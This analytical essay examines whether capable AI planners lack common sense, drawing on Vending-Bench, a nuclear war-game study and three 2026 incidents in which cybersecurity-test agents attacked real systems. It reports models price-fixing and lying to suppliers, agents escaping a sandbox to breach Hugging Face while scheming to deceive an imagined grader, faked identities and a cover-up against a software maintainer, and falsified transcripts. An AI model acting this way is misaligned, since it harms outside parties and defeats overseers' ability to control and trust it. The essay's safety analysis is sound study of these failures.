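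Sol's conduct is almost the reverse of Claudius's. Claudius showed neither strategy nor sense when it sold metal at a loss because a customer asked nicely. Sol proposed a price agreement in order to undercut it, which suggests that it could predict what its rivals would do. Of the four causes, the first three don't fit Sol's behavior. If Sol failed, it did so by pursuing profit without the respect for law and promises that most people would expect of a manager. Because the instructions and scoring reward only the final balance, Sol may also have treated the contest as a game in which bluffing was allowed.

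Other models behaved in similar ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5's plan to lock a competitor "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The model also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and in separate business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was more honest but did worse at the business than Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deceptive or power-seeking episodes of the kind found in earlier models, though Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels. Two models are too few to show that dishonesty improves results, but a test that measures only money gives developers no reason to train models to be honest.

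Business has been slower with real machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the company had by then installed seven of them in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of just over $14,000 before deducting what the agents paid for the goods.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, set up a contest with much higher stakes, at least on paper. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. A turn went as follows:

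1. Each model assessed the situation, the honesty of its opponent and its own ability to predict what would happen.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an action and then chose one, which could be different. Neither side saw the other's announcement or choice until the turn was over.
4. The game moved territory towards whichever side had escalated further. A big enough lead won outright, and in games with a deadline, the side that was ahead when time ran out won.

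The models chose from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of going further than the model intended, and its opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
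| Wins over other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions within 50 points of the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |

Claude showed a pattern of deception. Its minor actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once it reached the nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents didn't adjust, although they could see this in the record of recent turns.

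Payne somewhat overstates the case in calling the deception spontaneous. The models had to give an announcement and an action separately, and to assess every turn whether the opponent could be trusted, which strongly encouraged them to consider lying. Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, but one of the two leaders was already described in his briefing as unpredictable, with a style that was "intuitive with bravado". The models kept their distinctive habits when they switched sides, so the briefings can't fully explain their behavior.

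The forecasts also look more accurate than they were. All non-nuclear actions, from doing nothing to all-out conventional war, fall between 0 and 100 points, so a forecast of 50 would count as accurate for any of them. The models' worst mistakes came when a rival changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left before a deadline, and it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. Models often fail in the same way on the car wash question, identifying the relevant point but not using it in their answer.

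Because no people played, these results can't show that the models were superhuman. Their strategic reasoning was good enough to be interesting, but it failed in fairly ordinary ways.

### Reckless, or just playing to win?

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither copy did more than hint at nuclear weapons. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

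The game rewarded this behavior, which would be monstrous in a human leader. The side that escalated more gained territory. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until a player had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more effective. Mutual destruction required both sides to launch an all-out attack in the same turn, which removed much of the fear of retaliation that restrains real governments. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. The players couldn't die, and civilian deaths didn't count against their scores.

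A model that understood all this could escalate in the game without lacking judgement. Payne finds it troubling that the models never made concessions, but refusing was reasonable play, because a concession would have lost territory and, according to the prompts, backing down would lead to disaster.

GPT-5.2's behaviour fits this explanation less well. In games without a deadline, it recognised that opponents were exploiting its restraint but stayed restrained, and it lost every game against another model. Even when it launched nuclear strikes, it promised to avoid population centres, which did nothing for its score. A player that saw only a game would have no reason to spare imaginary civilians. Payne suspects that training from human feedback had given GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that pressure could overcome. If so, it was pursuing something besides victory, which arguably made it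 a better leader even though it weakened its strategy.

Deadlines apparently changed that, since GPT-5.2 won most of the games with a deadline. But Payne acknowledges that these games also used different scenarios, some of which threatened the player with destruction. That threat may have affected the results more than the deadline did.

Payne's study had no human players. They would help to show whether the models' judgement was unusual, because people in a war game also know that nobody will die. The study cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. That is some evidence of poorer judgement, though it comes from older models and a different game.

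In a real crisis, common sense would include questioning whether a warning is true. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. Payne's models also received warnings of an imminent attack, but the game gave them no way to investigate, so the results don't show whether they would have doubted the warnings as Petrov did.

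## When a capable agent does something absurd or harmful, has it misunderstood?

Petrov had to decide whether the attack on his screen was real, and in the summer of 2026 several AI agents had to decide the same about the computers they were attacking. They were taking security tests in which a model plays a hacker and has to retrieve secret text, called a flag, from another machine. In three cases, some of them went outside the test and acted against real companies or people.

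In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior". The name fits in that the agents attacked outsiders without being told to, in order to complete tasks people had given them. But a genie can cause a disaster either by misunderstanding the wish or by understanding it and going ahead anyway. Finding out which of these a real agent did requires reading the records.

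### Told that nothing was real

The clearest evidence of a misreading is in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in total. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Such tests often include realistic details, so a target that looked real wasn't in itself a sign that something had gone wrong.

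Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and broke into its system. Each time, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of the runs, it then decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

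While planning to publish a malicious software package in a public registry, Claude Mythos 5 noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". That concern was right, but the model then decided that it was in a simulation after all. One reason was that it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. The other was that the computers gave the year as 2026. People use a model after the date its training text stops, so it should expect an unfamiliar year and not treat one as evidence of a simulation.

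Mythos 5 also worked hard to open the account it needed, and at one point tried to raise money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. When automated scanners began to install it, Mythos 5 thought they were scripted characters.

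The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. For most of the run it treated everything it reached as simulated. Then it noticed that the machine belonged to an account with no connection to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without a reminder. A system whose only problem was a misreading should behave this way, changing course once it has the correct fact.

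Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It says that models that recognised a real system kept going because they assumed it was part of the challenge. By Anthropic's description, this explanation fits only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. In the other two, the model apparently knew that the system wasn't part of the challenge and continued anyway, for reasons the company doesn't give. Anthropic has an interest in the more innocent explanation. It notes that its newest model behaved best, but rightly adds that three incidents with different tasks aren't a controlled comparison.

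Mythos 5 is harder to classify than the other two. It started with a true belief, then gave it up for poor reasons and adopted a false one that let it continue the task. In a person, we would suspect wishful thinking. Even if a model has no wishes, training that rewards finished tasks could favour whatever reasoning lets it finish.

### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary examiner

The agents that attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face knew it was real. In July 2026 they escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to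 be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents' reasoning shows that many of them considered what they were doing to be cheating, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July, before METR's investigation, that the models may not have. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using the stolen credentials. A third acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should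 continue." A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

So these agents didn't misread whether their target was real. They were badly wrong about how OpenAI would mark their work.

Each agent had to capture its flag by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, and for many of the programs this was probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Within hours, the agents had worked out what the flags must be without doing the tasks. They didn't simply hand them in, because they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that an AI examiner would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

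There was no such examiner. According to METR, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the imagined examiner, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. METR had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring system, which was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.

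OpenAI's report emphasizes that second motive and describes agents trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR's account is probably more accurate, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. But METR didn't have time to check the AI's sorting in detail, and it acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to separate.

The agents showed impressive strategic ability. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators, built shared tools and persuaded some agents to ruin their own chances in experiments that might help the others. They did all this for a goal they could have reached on the first day. The belief that misled them was understandable, because a student who has read that examiners check for cheating would expect them to check. Their reasoning from that belief was less sensible. Some agents thought, for reasons METR couldn't determine,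 that Hugging Face's systems might be involved in running the programs they had been told to exploit. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

The agents disregarded the limits of their task, much like the genie that knows but doesn't care, though some of them cared a little. OpenAI traces this disregard partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time there and earned its reward. OpenAI found that this sort of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

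### A campaign against a stranger

In the third case, it is unclear what the agent believed. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a security challenge given to seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

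The cover-up shows that Mythos 5 could predict what would make a person suspicious, but not that it thought the person was real, since the same tactics would be useful against a fictional maintainer in an exercise. AISI says its analysis so far gives "a mixed picture". According to its technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so these agents had less excuse for thinking they were in an exercise than the agents Anthropic had told they had no access.

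AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. The constraint was implicit, like the top on McCarthy's bird cage. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without exceeding the task's limits. But AISI points out that agents also exceeded them in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

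### How much does the written reasoning prove?

Most of the evidence about what these agents believed comes from their chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents openly planned there to falsify the record of their actions to fool the examiner, and they didn't seem worried that the examiner might read the plan. METR isn't sure why, but one possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. A model that has never been penalized for what it writes there has little reason to disguise it. If an agent admits in its chain of thought that an attack is out of scope, the admission therefore deserves considerable weight as evidence of what the agent believed.

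An agent's statement that everything is simulated deserves less weight, because it may not be the reason for what the agent does next. GLM-5.1 often recognised that a request was impossible and then carried it out, so a model can act against its own reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, and then that it wasn't on the real internet. We can't tell from the text whether it would have held back without the second conclusion. An agent that never mentions whether its target is real is even harder to interpret, because it may have taken the answer for granted or never considered the question.

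The records can be faulty too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though the cases it noticed were small and obvious tests. Three people had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying but can't rule it out.

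Testers could learn more from an experiment than from a confession. They could give a model the same task many times in a sealed copy of the internet, sometimes telling it that the network was live and sometimes that it was simulated. If Mythos 5 published its package equally often either way, its belief that it was in a simulation would not explain why it published. If it stopped whenever it believed the network was live, its safety training would look much better.

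After the attack, OpenAI built a slightly similar test, which measured how often agents compromise systems outside their task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's products, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the test doesn't separate their effects. Still, it suggests that the agents' disregard for limits wasn't a fixed aim they would pursue under any conditions. It can't show whether the instructions reminded them of a limit they were neglecting or made them expect trouble if they crossed it.

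### Errors that scatter

A system might also act harmfully because it is erratic, rather than because it has a false belief or a different aim. Given the same task and the same information, it may behave well on one attempt and badly on the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of models' error comes from this inconsistency.

Researchers gave models the same questions repeatedly and split the average error into squared bias and variance. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average.

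- Total error = bias² + variance
- Incoherence = variance ÷ total error

Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are entirely random. Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each, with a wrong answer scored as 1 and a right answer as 0.

1. It always gets the first two questions right, so they add no error.
2. The third is the car wash question, and the model says "walk" three times out of ten. Its average is 0.3, so its bias² is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
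3. The variance of a score that is 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
4. Averaged over the three questions, bias² is 0.03 and variance is 0.07, so the total error is 0.10.
5. Incoherence is 0.07 ÷ 0.10 = 0.7. In other words, 70% of the error is scatter.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed to recommend driving in any of Jo's first 20 trials, would have an incoherence of 0 on that question.

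Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. The researchers also trained small networks from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

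In all of these settings, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because incoherence was also higher when a model happened to think for longer than usual about the same question. However, deliberately allowing models to reason more made them slightly more coherent, and combining several attempts at a question reduced the variation in their answers.

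Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on hard ones. In the optimiser experiment, bigger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable AI will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

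The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. If the model in the example cut its bias² from 0.03 to 0.005 and its variance from 0.07 to 0.045, its total error would halve, but its incoherence would rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

The measure also scores any rare failure as highly incoherent, although a system can be unpredictable about whether it will misbehave and still act purposefully once it starts. For a single yes-or-no outcome that goes wrong with probability p, incoherence is 1 − p. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs for AISI, or about 21%. If those runs had all repeated the same test, the incoherence of its misconduct would be 0.79, which suggests erratic behavior. But in its worst sequence of actions, it used false identities in a sustained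 campaign to get one piece of code approved.

A low score isn't good evidence of a goal either. Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash every time, but it was repeating a mistake, not trying to get people to exercise more. The measure distinguishes scattered errors from consistent ones, but it can't show whether a consistent error comes from misreading or from disregard for what people want.

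The exam-style questions in the study also gave models little to gain by misbehaving. OpenAI's agents had days to work, tasks they couldn't complete and a shared interest in deceiving the scorer, and hundreds of them converged on the same target. This doesn't refute the study, because the agents were sending one another instructions and so weren't acting independently. But it fits poorly with the idea that long tasks mostly make agents incoherent.

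### What each diagnosis predicts

Each diagnosis implies that a different remedy should work.

| | Misreading | Disregard | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same run | The error recurs while the misleading facts stay the same | The conduct recurs whenever it pays | The result changes for no visible reason |
| Supply the true facts | The harmful act stops | The aim stays the same, though the method may change | Little changes |
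| Take the majority of several attempts | No help | No help | The occasional error is outvoted |
| Change what training rewards | Little effect unless it teaches the model to check | The aim may change | Helps if it rewards consistency |

The majority vote works for answers but not for most actions. If one agent in ten publishes malware in a public registry, the malware is still published even though the other nine left the registry alone.

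Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That is plausible for the research model, which stopped on its own when it learned the truth, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which learned the truth four times. OpenAI's agents had been told clearly which method they were allowed to use, and according to METR they discussed this at length and made enormous efforts to get around it.

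They might still have left Hugging Face alone if someone had told them the truth about the examiner. They would then have had no reason to investigate how it worked, and could have handed in the flags they hadn't earned.

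## Could the gap persist in a system that out-plans people in the real world?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were badly wrong about how an examiner would mark their work. Breaking into a computer depends mainly on facts about the computer, so their false belief about the examiner didn't stop them. The claim that a brilliant strategist can't misunderstand ordinary things assumes that overpowering people requires an accurate model of them, which is probably true only in some kinds of contest.

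### What a winning plan has to know

In a board game, a winning plan uses almost no everyday knowledge. A Go program needs the rules and a way to judge who is ahead, but it doesn't need the facts that stones are hard and that opponents can get tired. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess. They consider him good only for a human, since it is no longer very difficult to write a program that plays far better. Like Moravec, they note that humans evolved to survive in the physical world, not to play chess. This suggests that it will be harder for machines to surpass people at dealing with other people, which our ancestors had to do every day, than at chess.

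Technical work with clear feedback, such as finding security holes or designing new materials, uses a little more everyday knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold doesn't plan strategically, because nothing responds to its predictions. But a system that planned a series of experiments, choosing each one based on the last result, would need strategic ability and might need little common sense.

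How much common sense a system needs depends on the laboratory. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner points out that machines can already run some kinds of materials research, mixing a compound and measuring its properties automatically. But in her husband's chemistry lab, he builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and has to figure out why. On her last visit, somebody had taped a takeaway container to the equipment.

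In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. The model did about 12 years' worth of human work in two days and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, though Mollick concludes that an expert still has to handle such cases. The model lacked access rather than common sense, but even with an email account, it would have needed to know how to ask a busy stranger for a favour.

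Contests among people and institutions involve everyday knowledge at nearly every step. One of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown University spends most of her time managing their research centre's finances. She has to know which guidance documents are out of date, who can approve an exception and whether to phone them or write. She also has to stay on good terms with people so that they will help. Toner doesn't consider this the peak of human intellect, but nobody could put all the knowledge the job requires into a prompt.

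This kind of knowledge matters even more when there is an opponent. Suppose an AI system is competing for a contract to run a city's buses. It would help to know things that aren't in the official documents: that the council won't sign anything controversial just before an election, that drivers who learn about their new shifts from the newspaper may strike, and that the transport director still resents one bidder over something that happened years ago.

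A clever strategist might avoid the problem by choosing a contest that suits it. For example, it could steal the other bidders' emails instead of trying to understand the bidders, which would turn a social problem into a technical one. But it would have to know its own weaknesses, and AI systems aren't always good at that. Toner describes a project in which several models competed to sell merchandise online. Gemini lost and wrote a blog post blaming technical faults, such as a "publish" button that didn't respond. An editor's note said that, with one exception, the faults weren't real and Gemini had just failed to click properly.

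### Would poor judgement catch up with it?

A system that plans against people has to predict what they will do, and its plans tend to fail when it predicts wrongly. Training that rewards success should therefore improve its model of people, at least where mistakes have visible consequences.

Poor judgement may also make it hard to plan at all. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview from November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes a man who stopped feeling emotions after some kind of brain damage. The man could still speak fluently, solve small puzzles and do well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

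Sutskever suspects that emotions work like what AI researchers call a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it before the game ends. KataGo has a good value function for Go, but nobody has built one as good for running a company or a country.

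If long plans in the open world depend on such a sense, a system without it would be good at puzzles and bad at planning, like the patient, rather than a brilliant strategist with one weakness. The patient's case does show that someone can do well on tests and still be unable to run his own life. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Sutskever was recalling the case from memory and a lack of emotion isn't the same as a lack of common sense.

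Rivals would also look for the system's weaknesses. Toner stresses how much this varies between uses of AI. A scientist has no reason to trick the model that helps with her research. But a company whose AI deals with strangers online has to expect people to trick it, and an army faces an enemy with every incentive to do so.

However, real opponents may not get as much practice as KataGo's attackers did. A general who faces a new military AI might get only one attempt. Secrecy can protect a flawed strategist for a while, but opponents can get plenty of practice against a model that anyone can download or rent.

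Developers would be looking for weaknesses too. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel argues that planes and the Linux operating system became reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He isn't sure why superhuman AI would be different.

Companies have a commercial motive to fix whatever is holding their products back. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. For example, AI could already summarise a book well enough for a presentation, but it had to produce the slides by writing code, and they were rather dull. Once Google's image generator was good enough to make each slide as a picture, the results abruptly improved. Weak common sense might be a reverse salient for real-world planning. If so, fixing it would close the gap and also make the system a much more effective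 strategist, perhaps with little warning.

Some people expect AI to repair its own weaknesses once it can do AI research by itself. Toner thinks they might be right, and Morris and colleagues concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacks, although they expect jaggedness to last. But a system can fix only the weaknesses that it or somebody else has noticed, and Gemini failed to notice its own when it blamed the website.

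### What could keep the gap open?

To matter, the gap only has to last until some system can out-plan people. Toner compares AI progress to hot and cold fluid in a box. The fluid will eventually reach a single temperature, but hot and cold patches can swirl around for a long time first. Her view allows for AI eventually surpassing people at everything, but she thinks the order in which abilities arrive deserves more attention.

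Mollick discusses a more optimistic view from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argues that AI may eventually exceed people even at the things it does worst, because its abilities keep growing while human abilities stay roughly fixed. AI's abilities would still be uneven, but the unevenness would no longer matter. Mollick replies that some weaknesses may be hard to fix. His example from December 2025 was memory, since language models didn't permanently learn from new tasks.

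The usual reason to expect the gap to last is weaker for real-world strategy. Karpathy argues that training works best where software can check the answers, but Toner lists business strategy among the tasks that are hard to check. It can take years to find out whether a strategy worked, and even then the company may just have been lucky. Strategy and common sense are therefore hard to train in the same way, so Karpathy's account gives little reason to expect a system that is brilliant at real-world strategy but hopeless at common sense.

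Training AI systems by having them compete with one another, known as self-play, could get around this. Sutskever told Patel that self-play is "too narrow" because it develops only skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategising. He meant this as a criticism, but training that develops only those skills is also a fairly direct way to produce a strategist without common sense.

Such a system would learn mostly about opponents like itself, as KataGo did. A negotiating system trained only against copies of itself might fail to predict that a shopkeeper would turn down a good offer because the buyer was rude.

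Sutskever thinks models have uneven abilities because they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He asks Patel to imagine one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find and then make up more.

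He also suspects that researchers unintentionally design training tasks to resemble the tests they want a new model to pass. This would help explain why a model could do so well on hard tests and still get stuck in a silly loop. When a user points out a bug, the model apologises and fixes it but introduces another. When the user points out the second, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

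Models have improved since then. In 2026, their scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to more than 60%, which would be surprising if they could do only what they had practised. Sutskever doesn't think the problem is permanent. He regards people as proof that better learning is possible and guessed that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. His remarks are evidence that a gap can last through several generations of models, but weaker evidence that it will last indefinitely.

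Goldfeder and colleagues think AI should remain specialised. Any system has limited resources, and practice at one task can make it worse at another, so a system that only folds proteins should do that better than one that also does laundry. They add that planning becomes intractable in the worst case if a system must be ready for anything, while a specialist can ignore most possibilities. Specialists can also surpass people without imitating them, through self-play or large-scale search.

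This is a good argument for specialising in proteins, but a weaker one for specialising in open-world strategy, because a system that has to outmanoeuvre a government can't decide in advance to ignore most of what people might do. The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem that no single method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all mathematically possible problems, and the ones people face have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and planning a business and understanding its customers surely do.

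Sutskever also expects specialists, but for economic reasons. A company that has spent a fortune making its AI extremely good at litigation would have a lead that others might not bother to challenge. Patel objected that a single company whose AI learns like a person could have copies of it learn every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was strongly against it.

### Borrowed common sense

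A planner might not need its own common sense if another part of the system supplies it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that general superhuman ability doesn't require a general superhuman agent, because a collection of specialised services could provide it. These could include services that create new services and models that predict what people would approve of. In such a system, the planner could work without any knowledge of family photographs, as long as another component stopped it from deleting them.

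Drexler wrote before ChatGPT, and a single language model now does many jobs that might once have needed separate systems. Still, developers commonly combine models with search engines, code interpreters and other models, so part of his picture has held up. The gap could persist in one component of such a system while the whole behaved sensibly. People can also supply the missing common sense, as physicians did for MYCIN. Toner calls such combinations of humans and AI centaurs and expects them to remain useful for quite a long time.

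The weak point is that the planner has to recognise when it needs help. A model that recommends walking to the car wash hasn't detected its oversight, so nothing prompts it to consult a model with better common sense. The safest solution is to check every step, whether or not the planner flags it.

### Two hundred steps

Suppose that a plan has 200 steps and that each step carries a 0.5% chance of a blunder that ruins everything. If the blunders are independent, the plan succeeds only if the system gets through all 200:

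- 0.995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.37

A system that avoids disaster on 99.5% of its steps would therefore fail almost two times out of three.

Now suppose that a checker catches and repairs nine in ten of these blunders. The chance of an unrepaired blunder falls to 0.05% per step:

- 0.9995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.90

Checking raises the success rate from 37% to 90% without improving the planner's own judgment. But the same system's success rate falls back to 37% when a plan has 2,000 steps, so longer plans need better checking.

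The chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, where e is the chance of an error at each step. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2024 lecture in which Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, used this formula to argue that language models become unreliable over long stretches. The formula is too pessimistic for today's agents because it assumes that every error is final. Agents often notice their mistakes and recover, and OpenAI's worked for days.

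If the checker is another language model, though, it may catch fewer than nine in ten blunders. Claudius's chief executive was a copy of the same model and missed many of the same things. A model from a different company might not do much better. Patel finds it "crazy" how similar such models are, and Sutskever thinks this is because they are all trained on much the same data.

Averages can be even more misleading when an opponent is involved. Suppose all the blunders come from ten unusual kinds of situation, each of which turns up by chance in one step out of 2,000 and always causes a fatal mistake. Together they produce the same average blunder rate as before, 0.5% per step. The developers then find and fix nine of the ten, so the success rate rises to 90%.

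An opponent who knows about the tenth weakness and can trigger it once will win every time. An opponent with an even chance of triggering it cuts the system's success rate to about 45%. The repairs still help, because the opponent now has one weakness to find instead of ten. But the 90% figure applies only when situations arise by chance, and a good opponent creates them deliberately.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the tenth situation. A situation that arises once in 10,000 trials has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000. A chatbot with millions of users will still run into it, and somebody will probably complain. Patel's argument from planes and Linux works well in such cases, but it works badly for a war or a seizure of power, which nobody can repeat thousands of times to see what goes wrong.

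A very large gap seems unlikely to persist in a system that keeps winning long contests against alert people, because its opponents would exploit the gap or its developers would notice it and try to close it. Smaller gaps in unusual situations could last much longer, because neither practice nor testing would reveal them. A large gap might also persist in a system that attacks quickly through computers, or in one that has people to correct it.

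### Safer or more dangerous?

Morris and colleagues describe two ways a gap could affect safety. The first is the "Golem Problem", named after the clay figure of Jewish folklore. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and no common sense might pursue its objective without foreseeing the consequences. On the other hand, a very uneven system might lack the range of skills to carry out a complicated plan alone. It would depend on people for the missing skills, so it would be less likely to escape their control than a system that was good at everything.

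Both seem right in different circumstances, depending partly on how many steps the harm takes. An AI that manages a city's water might shut off a district to meet a pressure target, forgetting the hospital there. That does the damage in one step, before anyone has time to outwit the AI. By contrast, an AI that secretly tries to take over a company would have to get past auditors, employees and competitors for months. Any of them might notice something odd, and an AI with poor common sense would do odd things more often.

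Better common sense prevents accidents when a system is trying to help people, but it also helps a system that is working against people predict them and avoid suspicion. A developer who isn't sure which kind of system they have can't assume that adding common sense will make it safer, although for everyday products it almost certainly does.

A low success rate isn't very comforting if a hostile system can keep trying. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 90% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt would normally put people on their guard, so the calculation applies mainly to attempts that nobody notices. The attempts also might not be independent, because if copies of one model share blind spots, they might all fail for the same reason.

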